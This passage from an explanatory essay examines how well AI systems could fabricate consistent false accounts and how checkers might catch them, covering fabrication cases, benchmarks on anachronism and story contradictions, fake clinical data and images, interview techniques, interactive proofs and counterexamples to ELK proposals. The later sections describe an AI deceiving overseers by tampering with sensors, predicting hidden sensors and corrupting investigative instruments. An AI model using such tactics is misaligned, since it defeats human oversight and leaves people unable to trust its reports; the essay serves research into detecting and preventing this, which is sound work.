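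In May 1998 *The New Republic* published a story that failed at this boundary. Stephen Glass wrote that a 15-year-old hacker named Ian Restil had broken into a software company called Jukt Micronics and posted every employee's salary on its website. Adam Penenberg, a reporter for *Forbes*'s website, told the journalism magazine AJR that he first assumed the story was true and that he had missed it. He then asked hackers he trusted, who had heard of none of it, and searched the web for the company. Neither Restil nor Jukt Micronics existed. Salon (1998) pointed out that Glass had also invented several organisations whose names should have made any knowledgeable technology editor suspicious.

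Penenberg did not need to find a contradiction within the article. As he explained in *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (1998), his difficulty was proving that something or someone does not exist. A missing trace is good evidence of this only where the real thing would almost certainly have left one. A large software company would have left traces, but a teenager using a false name might not.

### Can a clever enough search always find a story that fits?

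Fitting an account to fixed facts is an example of *constraint satisfaction*, the computer science term for choosing values for unknowns so that every condition on a list holds. In a Sudoku, the printed digits are fixed and the solver must fill in the rest without breaking a rule. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the puzzle to show that finding an answer can be painstaking even when checking it takes seconds. For the brake company, the unknowns are the date, the room and who attended, and the fixed facts are the airline's list and the repair log.

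Large puzzles of this kind can be extremely hard. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a method that is much faster in general. A fabricator who writes records piecemeal has a problem of the same form, because they must choose one version of every record so that no two clash. Each possible version is like a user, and two versions that don't clash are like friends. If each record has five possible versions, ten records give about ten million combinations and a hundred give about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

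Imagining the whole event first does not always avoid the problem. Diffusion models, a type of AI that generates images, can quickly generate a plausible image. But *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that generating one that also fits a set of fixed measurements can be impractically slow. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

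Roughly, they considered data in which one half is a random string and the other half is that string scrambled by a one-way function. A program can easily produce both halves by choosing the string first. If somebody fixes the scrambled half in advance, the program has to work backwards to the string, which a one-way function makes impractical. It could instead keep generating examples until one fits, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If an imagined meeting had an even chance of fitting each outside record, the company would need about a thousand attempts to fit ten records and about a billion to fit thirty.

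Settling for an account that fits most of the facts doesn't always help either. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat*, 2026). Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a leading approximation method is as hard as problems like Fortnow's.

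An AI might discover faster methods, but one recent discovery would not help a fabricator. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the long-standing hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many yes-or-no conditions, must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new method does not help with many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

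These results all concern the worst case, which a fabricator rarely faces. Fortnow notes that even if no fast general method exists, existing software and neural networks may work well on the problems people care about. The brake company's puzzle is so small that anyone with the airline's list and the repair log could look for a workable date and room by hand.

Sometimes, though, no date fits the records. Suppose the committee's rules require five of its six members to be in the room. The laboratory sent the test report on 15 March and the factory began making the brakes on 20 March, so the meeting must fall between those dates. If hospital and airline records place two members elsewhere throughout that period, only four could have attended, and an easy search shows that no date works. The company could claim that the committee met by video instead, but that claim would have to fit the video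 provider's records.

### Can an account be too clean?

Genuine records contain misspelt names, missing pages and wrong dates, so a large set without a single slip may look suspicious. If one genuine record in twenty contains a slip, and slips occur independently, a hundred genuine records will all be clean only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A fabricator who never slips is therefore about 170 times as likely as a real office to produce a clean set of a hundred. For the brake company's four records the factor is only about 1.2, which is almost worthless as evidence.

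Experiments on liars give some support to this suspicion. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* suggests that good liars may be more consistent than truth-tellers, because they often just repeat what they said before, while truth-tellers rebuild a memory each time they describe it. The thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* reports an experiment with 150 participants in which liars were unexpectedly more consistent than truth-tellers within a single statement, but repeated fewer details from one interview to the next when the interviewer changed the format of the questions. An investigator who treated consistency alone as a sign of lying would accuse many honest people.

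A capable fabricator could also add mistakes, but they would have to be believable. Real errors have causes, and one cause can affect several numbers at once. For example, if researchers forget to remove excluded participants from a group's head count, several of that group's averages may look impossible. Random typing errors would not produce that pattern. But a fabricator who imagined the researchers' carelessness along with the study could work out the resulting errors the same way it worked out the study's other details.

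### The cost of being vague

A fabricator can avoid many contradictions by giving fewer details. If the minutes date the meeting only to "March" and name no room, the repair log can't contradict them and the airline's passenger list is of little use in checking them. *Come lie with me*, a study of group deception, observed pairs of people preparing for a joint interview. The lying pairs tried to agree on a simple, consistent story. The honest pairs also put effort into agreeing on a story, but they wanted to be truthful and detailed.

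A vague false account is less likely to be contradicted than a detailed one, but it is also less convincing to someone who checks it. Suppose each outside record that bears on a false account has a 20 per cent chance of contradicting it, and no record contradicts a true one. A detailed false account that ten records bear on would pass all ten checks about 11 per cent of the time, so passing them multiplies the odds that an account is true by about 9. A vague false account that only one record bears on would pass 80 per cent of the time, so passing multiplies the odds by just 1.25. A fabricator escapes this trade-off if the audience is impressed by detail but never checks it, as happened with some of Drewe's buyers.

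The purpose of the lie also limits how vague it can be. The regulator needs to know which design the committee approved and whether enough members were present, and can ask for anything the minutes leave out. Evasive answers would look suspicious, but honest people who have forgotten a meeting from two years ago will also be vague.

### Which of these obstacles would skill remove?

Internal contradictions, impossible averages and excessive tidiness all result from limited skill. A fabricator who plans one event in enough detail and knows what ordinary mistakes look like can avoid them.

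Hard searches are also limits of skill, since more computation would eventually finish them, but the hardest might need more than any computer could supply. This gives checkers only limited protection, because fabricators usually choose their own lies and can pick ones that are easy to fit to the known facts.

When no version of the story fits the existing records, the company is limited by its lack of access to them. A more intelligent company would realise sooner that its committee could not have met, but it would still have to alter the hospital's or the airline's records to make the story work. The company has to be vague mostly because it doesn't know what other records contain. It avoids naming a room because it doesn't know what is in the landlord's log, and it could name one safely if it could read the log.

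## How consistent are AI fabrications now?

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems avoid contradictions and anachronisms, as a forger would need to. Few of their experiments involve deliberate deception. Historians want to know whether a model can write like someone in 1880, and computer scientists count the contradictions in long stories.

### Writing like someone from 1910

A forged letter has to read like writing from its supposed date. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They dated the results with a separate model trained to estimate when a text was written. GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose, even when it had twenty examples to imitate. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, did much better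 after fine-tuning (further training) on prose from those ten years. The estimated dates of its output almost exactly matched those of genuine passages.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. Experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from models and one from the period, and had to pick the real one. They picked the real answer 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent.

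The experts clearly did better than guessing, which would have found the real passage 25 per cent of the time. But when they chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's, they were right about 65 per cent of the time. One such judgement would multiply the odds that a letter was genuine by less than two.

The task was harder without a genuine passage for comparison. When three expert readers judged answers one at a time, they called 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, but agreed only moderately. An archivist with one doubtful letter is in much the same position. Readers can also be too suspicious. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two humanities scholars mistook about 40 per cent of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text, though two people are a tiny sample.

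### The right date but the wrong voice

Those OpenAI models are now old, and *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting for the answer. One asks what *The Theosophical Forum* might have printed in 1903 about the fate of the soul after death. Another asks how a radio hobbyist's textbook of 1924 would explain the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The right answer to this second question is that there isn't enough information, because nobody had such an antenna until the 1940s.

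Chronologic scores content and style separately. For content, AI judges compare each answer with genuine period answers and, on harder questions, also with wrong answers. For style, one specially trained model estimates the date of the prose and another estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it. Prose that these two models could not distinguish from genuine period writing would score about 100 on both style measures.

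The table gives results for answers the models wrote freely. "Missing text" means filling a gap in a passage, and "writing" means composing a passage or a line of dialogue. A positive error means the prose seemed too modern.

| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge | Date | Error in years | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
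| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 105.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
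| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong settings | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

GPT-4o's prose seemed 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's was off by only four years. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7 for authenticity, so its prose can fit 1884 and still be recognisable as a language model's. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 sounded much more human but got worse at filling gaps and answering factual questions. Underwood and colleagues advise against relying much on the authenticity score because it seems to depend on habits that training can change.

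GPT-6 Astra had the best score for writing, 71.7, on a scale the researchers had set so that genuine answers would average 90. When people compared answers from two models, they preferred the higher-scoring model's answer about five percentage points more often than chance for every ten points between the scores. If the same pattern held between models and genuine text, which nobody has tested, readers would prefer the genuine passage to GPT-6 Astra's about 59 per cent of the time.

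Models often overdo the period style when they imitate nineteenth-century writing. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and the women are too pious. Other errors are much harder to spot. A medical textbook from 1888 calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "the primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but writers rarely put them together before 1960. Similarly, Times New Roman existed in 1973, the purported date of the Killian memos, but was rarely used in office memos.

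Models that reason before answering could usually recognise their own weak answers. For each of its answers that had scored below half marks, a model had to choose between that answer and the genuine one. The models chose correctly 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In an informal test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to find the two fakes among four sentences about sleeves, all supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It found both. It rejected one because the sentence described a sleeve at length without naming a fabric or a style, and a real fashion writer would have named them. Henke had noticed a similar emptiness in the Hitler Diaries.

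This ability could help forgers revise their drafts as well as help archivists reject forgeries. In the main experiment, though, the model had access to the genuine answer, which a forger or archivist normally wouldn't have.

### Models trained only on old text

A modern model that writes as a Victorian has to leave out everything it has learned about later events. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models only on old text. Talkie-1930 was trained on English text written before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on books, court records and parliamentary debates from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

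Such a model treats old prose as normal. A separate part of Chronologic measured which of several answers each model rated most probable. Talkie-1930 chose the genuine answer on 39.5 per cent of the missing-text questions, compared with 10.8 per cent for the larger Qwen2.5 72B, which often gave modern wording a higher probability.

But these models contain much less knowledge, even of events before their cutoff dates. When Luo and colleagues asked about such events, the better version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for 6.2 per cent of these events, and Talkie-1930 did so for 34.5 per cent. A forger who relied on TypewriterLM would be unlikely to mention the Second World War by accident but would get much of the nineteenth century wrong.

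It is hard even to guarantee that a historical language model's training data contains nothing from after its cutoff date. TypewriterLM's output included some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to serial publications that the library catalogue dated by the year the series began, which let later volumes through the filter.

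*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports a worse problem with a Chinese model meant to be trained on nothing written after 1840. The first attempt at sorting the books confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the Liang dynasty of 502–557. A repaired collection still contained editorial notes from 1914 and 1921. But such leaks rarely appear in what the models write. No model Luo and colleagues tested showed knowledge of more than 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff.

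### Contradictions in long stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had another AI model search the stories for contradictions. In one story, a patient was named Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. In another, a lady in Victorian London took out an iPhone.

The reasoning version of GPT-5 had the lowest rate, with 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one every 88,000 words. The rate was 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.711 for GPT-4o, which wrote only about 1,200 words per story. Most errors were in factual details or the order of events.

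The number of errors generally grew in proportion to a story's length, though *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models make fewer errors per word in longer stories.

Newer experiments include novel-length stories. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Their system keeps a record of each character's situation, past events and unresolved plot threads. The model updates this record after every chapter and can search earlier chapters for details.

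In 10,000-word stories, this reduced contradictions from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For GPT-5.6 Luna it reduced them from 8.0 to 6.8, though a simple running summary did slightly better. Contradictions did not become noticeably more frequent as the stories grew to 100,000 words. These results support the idea that an AI can keep a long invention consistent by settling details and looking them up later.

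These rates are far higher than GPT-5's in the earlier study, but that doesn't mean newer models are worse. The two studies counted contradictions differently, and the choice of AI judge can also change the count. Wan and Chen also found that when a judge read whole stories by an earlier version of their system, the reported error rate fell by about 40 per cent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40 per cent again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to judges failing to list every contradiction in so much text. A long false account therefore contains more contradictions, but someone who reads it all at once may find a smaller share of them.

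An AI agent that deceives several people over months would also have to remember what it had told each of them. In early 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* tested a related skill by having models run a simulated vending-machine business for long periods. Every model failed badly in some runs, for example because it misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and the test measured bookkeeping rather than lying.

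### Invented patients and invented references

In November 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to make up a clinical dataset. It covered 300 imaginary patients with keratoconus, an eye disease, and falsely indicated that one operation worked better than another.

The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to check the data GPT-4 had produced. They found that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, and that unusually many ages ended in 7 or 8. Measurements from before the operation also had no correlation with those from afterwards, whereas real measurements would be related because they come from the same eyes.

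*Tools of the data detective*, a review of statistical methods, distinguishes checks on raw data from checks on published summaries such as averages. All three flaws in the fake dataset were in the raw data, so someone who saw only the average result for each operation could not have found them.

Later models produce more convincing data. According to *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o could produce realistic data about surgical patients without real data to copy, and its data came close to a real dataset when researchers described that dataset's statistics to it. A model that matched each column separately would still fail Wilkinson and Lu's correlation test, but one that invented the patients before filling in their data could pass.

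People were fabricating convincing data before ChatGPT existed. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes an audit of 153 clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. Editors who examined the individual patients' data found false data in 44 per cent of the trials and judged that 26 per cent contained fabricated data. The article also cautions that invented patient records can be plausible enough to escape automated checks.

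References are easier to check because other people hold the records. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied 176 references for reviews of mental health research, and 35 did not exist. It gave 33 of these a DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a published article, but 21 of the DOIs led to unrelated papers and 12 led nowhere. The researchers had not asked for false references, and a model that searched a library catalogue could have avoided them. Still, the example shows that following a link can expose a false reference that looks correct on the page.

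### Photographs as evidence

People often send photographs to support refund requests and insurance claims. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of things such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. They showed 136 people without forensic training 20 images each, half of them real, and asked which were synthetic.

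The participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time, but their success depended heavily on the generator. They detected 93.0 per cent of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, 83.1 per cent from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, 62.4 per cent from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and 52.5 per cent from GPT-Image-1.5. They did no better than chance on Flux-2-Max (51.0 per cent) or Gemini-3-Pro-Image (48.5 per cent).

Four AI models made a different kind of mistake on the same images. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL never called a real photograph synthetic, but they detected only 44.1 per cent of the synthetic images on average. They detected 5.9 per cent of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

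Using several AI checkers helped less than one might hope because they often missed the same images. All four missed the same 38.8 per cent of the synthetic images, whereas only about 10 per cent would have escaped all of them if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors than the models' errors did with one another. For example, one participant rejected a picture of burnt toast beside fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it with high confidence.

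People also rejected 51.3 per cent of the real receipts, often because of creases, warped paper or uneven text, all of which are normal on real receipts.

The participants could not zoom in or see anything else about the case, which made their task harder than a real investigation, but they knew that some of the images were synthetic, which made it easier.

Even a flawless image can conflict with its caption. In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) took 4,406 captioned news photographs and used AI to change one detail in each, such as a flag, a uniform or a road sign, so that it no longer matched the caption. They tested whether models could tell the altered photographs from the originals. On a combined accuracy score out of 100, GPT-5.4-mini reached 53.9 and the best general-purpose model reached 64.0.

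Zeng and colleagues trained a model for the task, and it scored 94.9, or 90.3 when the edits introduced details it had not seen in training. So a model trained for the task can find contradictions that general models miss. But the researchers put a contradiction into every altered picture, while a competent forger would try to avoid contradictions.

### What gave away 112 fakes in Britain

Experiments leave out other evidence that real investigators use. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. All concerned false or misleading content that might have involved AI. The study counts the kinds of evidence in each fact check, and many had more than one.

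| Evidence | Cases out of 112 |
|---|---|
| Glitches in the picture or sound | 68 |
| Details that clashed with verified facts | 63 |
| No credible evidence to support the claim | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks | 36 |
| Statements from the people or companies concerned | 32 |
| Expert analysis | 19 |
| Track record of the account | 18 |
| Admission by the account | 11 |

Glitches included a soldier with three hands and a newsreader who paused in odd places. Better generators should remove most of these errors. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that fact-checkers already find them less often than three years ago.

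Outside evidence can also expose a fabricated image, however realistic it looks. An image of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in American custody showed him in different clothes from those in verified pictures. Another image supposedly showed a satellite that an Iranian missile had brought down, but there were no reports of such an attack, which would probably have left debris that governments and companies could detect.

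We can't tell from the counts how often fakes succeed. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, and they often drop investigations that reach no clear result. A fake good enough to leave them unsure is therefore less likely to be in the sample. Some of the items may also not have been made with AI. The fact-checkers were unequivocal about AI's role in only 33 cases and called it almost certain in another 13.

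### Better than humans and still inconsistent

A system can be better than any human at a task and still contradict itself. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It sometimes gave very different evaluations of two positions that were equivalent under the rules, such as a position and its mirror image.

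They found similar contradictions in systems that were not superhuman. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get better and then worse, though a record cannot get worse. A model that made bail decisions would release one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record.

A checker can find these errors without knowing the right answer. Someone who can't tell which side is winning a chess game can still see that two evaluations of the same position disagree. In a 2024 follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This relationship may not hold for a system that has planned its answers to agree.

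### What should we expect from stronger models?

On Chronologic, GPT-4o (summer 2024) scored 26.0 for writing, GPT-4.1 (spring 2025) scored 44.0, and GPT-5.6 (summer 2026) scored 71.7. GPT-6 Astra then scored 71.4, a difference much too small to be meaningful, and one release without improvement is weak evidence of a ceiling. Underwood and colleagues see no reason to think the remaining weaknesses are permanent, since models can often diagnose them.

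Most mistakes in these studies come from limited skill. A stronger model should write fewer stories in which a patient's name changes and invent patients whose measurements are properly related. Checks that depend on odd phrasing or extra hands will probably fail before checks against somebody else's records.

Few of the experiments test how a model handles facts it has never seen, but a side test for Chronologic did. To check whether models had memorised the books behind the questions, Underwood and colleagues took 16 of the books and removed names that were fictional or too obscure to work out. They gave four models, including GPT-5.4, about 100 words around each of 60 missing names. GPT-5.4 scored 93.1 on the benchmark's knowledge questions, but the four models recovered none of the names in a combined 240 attempts. A stronger model might have been trained on the books. If it hadn't, better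 reasoning would be little help in working out what a forgotten novelist had called a minor character.

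## Can checks the fabricator does not foresee still catch it?

A fabricator can fit its story only to evidence it knows about or can infer. The brake company could have moved its imaginary meeting out of Room 4 if it had known about the electricians. A checker can exploit such ignorance with a *held-out check*, one whose existence or content the checker hides from the party being checked. But a superhuman fabricator might work out what the checker is hiding.

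### Evidence kept back in police interviews

Suppose somebody steals a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police find a customer's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the detective begins by mentioning the fingerprints, a guilty customer can say he moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. If she first asks him to describe his visit, he will probably leave the briefcase out or deny touching it, and the fingerprints will contradict him. An innocent customer who moved the briefcase has no reason to hide having done so. *Police officers use of evidence to elicit admissions in a fictitious criminal case* also argues that disclosing the evidence at the start gives a guilty suspect a chance to build a story around it.

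Psychologists call this method the strategic use of evidence. In 2006, Swedish researchers tested it with 82 police trainees, only some of whom had learned it. The trainees interviewed 82 mock suspects, some of whom lied. Untrained interviewers judged 23 of 41 suspects correctly (56.1 per cent), and trained interviewers judged 35 of 41 correctly (85.4 per cent). Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, and the interviewers used those contradictions to detect the lies.

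For comparison, people average about 54 per cent accuracy across hundreds of lie-detection experiments. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) cites the 85.4 per cent figure and says many studies support the method. Reviews that pool these experiments generally agree that liars contradict the evidence more when interviewers reveal it late.

It is less clear how much this improves interviewers' judgements. In a later experiment, five police officers interviewed people who had played a computer game as either a terrorist or a builder. When the officers held all the evidence back until the end, they identified 54 per cent of the liars and 42 per cent of the truth-tellers, about the same as when they disclosed it at the start (53 and 47 per cent). They did better when they revealed it piece by piece, identifying 67 per cent of the liars and 74 per cent of the truth-tellers.

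A very capable liar can also counter withheld evidence by denying as little as possible. The thief can assume that the police might have fingerprints, camera footage and a witness, so he admits visiting the shop and moving the briefcase, and lies only about the wallet. He doesn't need to know which evidence the police hold, because his story fits anything an innocent customer could have left behind. It would still fail if the police had found the wallet in his car. Withheld evidence therefore works best against liars who deny more than they need to, and a superhuman AI would probably make that mistake less often.

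### How a weak checker can catch an all-powerful liar

Mathematicians have proved that random questions can expose a liar of unlimited intelligence, at least when the lie is about mathematics. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has only an ordinary computer but can ask random questions.

Suppose the prover tells a colour-blind checker that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The checker puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she did. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Greater intelligence can't improve his guesses, because nothing he sees depends on the coin.

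Random questions can also check a calculation that is too long for the checker to repeat. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

and add up its values for the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but the prover claims it is 10.

The checker asks the prover to add up the two cases for y and give the result as a formula in x. The correct formula is 7x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The prover needs values that add up to 10, so he answers 8x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks x at random from a thousand numbers, the two formulas will almost certainly give different values. She picks 5, where the prover's formula gives 41 and the correct one gives 36.

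He now has to defend 41 as the sum of g(5, 0) and g(5, 1). The true formula for g(5, y) is 10 + 16y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 36, so he sends 10 + 21y instead. The checker picks y = 7, for which his formula gives 157. She puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original formula and gets 122, which exposes him.

The prover had at most one chance in a thousand of escaping detection at each step. A formula of this kind with 100 variables would have about 10³⁰ cases to add up, but the checker would need only 100 steps. If she picked each number from a million possibilities, his total chance of escape would be at most 0.01 per cent. This resembles what Yudkowsky called contagion, since each false answer commits the prover to another until he reaches one that the checker can calculate. She can reveal each number once she has picked it, as long as she picks it after he has committed to a formula.

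In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomically long time. Shamir's theorem, which computer scientists write as IP = PSPACE, built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

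A checker can do more with two provers who can't communicate. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so colouring them with only three colours always gives two neighbours the same one. Suppose two provers claim to have avoided this. The checker asks each prover for the colour of one country. Half the time she asks both about the same country and expects the same answer. Otherwise she asks about two different countries and expects different answers.

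A single liar who heard both questions would always pass. Two liars in separate rooms can agree on a plan beforehand, but neither hears the other's question, so the plan has to fix a colour for each country. Even their best plan has a one in twelve chance of failing each round, and would survive a hundred rounds only about 0.02 per cent of the time. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a checker can verify answers by questioning two separated provers, even for problems whose full solutions could be exponentially long, a theorem known as MIP = NEXP.

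### Why the theorems don't cover claims about the world

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her commit adultery under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different kinds of tree. The elders could have agreed on a tree beforehand, whereas the liars with the map had no valid colouring to agree on. Most false stories about the world do have a consistent version, so two copies of an AI that had imagined the same event in enough detail could give matching answers when questioned separately.

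The checker of the sum could also settle the question by calculating g(5, 7), without trusting anyone. If an AI claims that a diamond is in a vault, there is nothing to calculate, so somebody has to look, and the AI may control what they see.

Random questions also worked because of the calculation's structure. Changing the total from 9 to 10 forced the prover to send a line that was wrong at almost every point, so nearly any number would have exposed him. But a false claim about one committee meeting leaves almost all other facts unchanged, so a random question about the company would probably miss it.

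### When the AI controls the sensors

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers an AI that can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", means getting an AI to report what it knows about things people can't observe directly. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens.

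The people train the AI to answer questions about the diamond and reward the answers that look right to them. They hope it will learn to report where the diamond is. It might instead learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe, a policy the Center calls the *human simulator*. Both policies earn the same reward as long as the camera shows the truth.

One proposal is to install extra sensors, such as microphones and seismographs, whose readings the AI is not asked to predict. People look at these readings before judging the AI's answers, so they may notice tampering that the ordinary camera missed. The Center's counterexample is an AI that notices the extra sensors or learns where people usually place them. It could then predict all the readings and answer as someone who had seen them would. It could do this without being certain that a sensor exists, by predicting what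 one would show.

Another proposal is to install randomly chosen sensors, train a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, and then ask it about sensors that nobody built. But every description in the training data came with a real sensor. If the model has learned that a described sensor doesn't exist, it might treat the description as a sign that something odd had happened to its data, and its prediction would be useless. And if the AI finds and alters every sensor, it would also have altered the imaginary one if people had built it, so a false reading could be the correct prediction.

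The value of hidden sensors depends heavily on how much the AI can reach. Suppose there are 100 places to hide a camera and the AI can tamper with 90 of them. One camera hidden at random would have a 10 per cent chance of staying intact. With three cameras, the chance that at least one stays intact would be 27 per cent. If the AI can tamper with all 100 places, hiding more cameras there doesn't help, even if their locations are secret.

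People could also investigate afterwards, for example by building an X-ray machine to see whether the vault is empty. That fails if the AI has corrupted the equipment used in the experiment or the instruments that record the result. If people ask an AI to design the experiment, the experiment might tamper with a vault that was intact and make it look suspicious, so a suspicious result would be weak evidence that something was wrong beforehand.

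One might hope that it takes fewer steps to reveal old tampering than to create new tampering. The Center answers with an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering in a way that takes N steps to undo. With N = 10, it spends 200 steps tampering and people need only 10 to reveal it. With N = 300, they need 300 steps, which is more than the 200 that a simple new attempt would take. The most thoroughly altered vault could therefore look safer than an untouched one. (The post itself uses N = 100, which by its own formula is slightly too small.)

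The last proposal is to detect hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. If slightly different actions would have made the camera show an absurd picture, people could infer that the real actions were suspicious. The counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that will cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Changing any one of those actions would then stop the tampering instead of making it visible.

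The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible, without estimating how likely they are, and it allows that the proposals may work in practice. In its most extreme example, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies and, if somebody breaks an egg, produce the sound and the yolk. For this to succeed, people must also notice nothing suspicious while the AI builds the machines. Such examples show that held-out sensors are not guaranteed to work, but they are weak evidence about how often the sensors would fail.

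### Can training make the AI honest?

If training could make an AI report what it knows, people would depend less on hidden sensors. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine when training can do this. They call an answer honest if it gives what the AI considers most probable.

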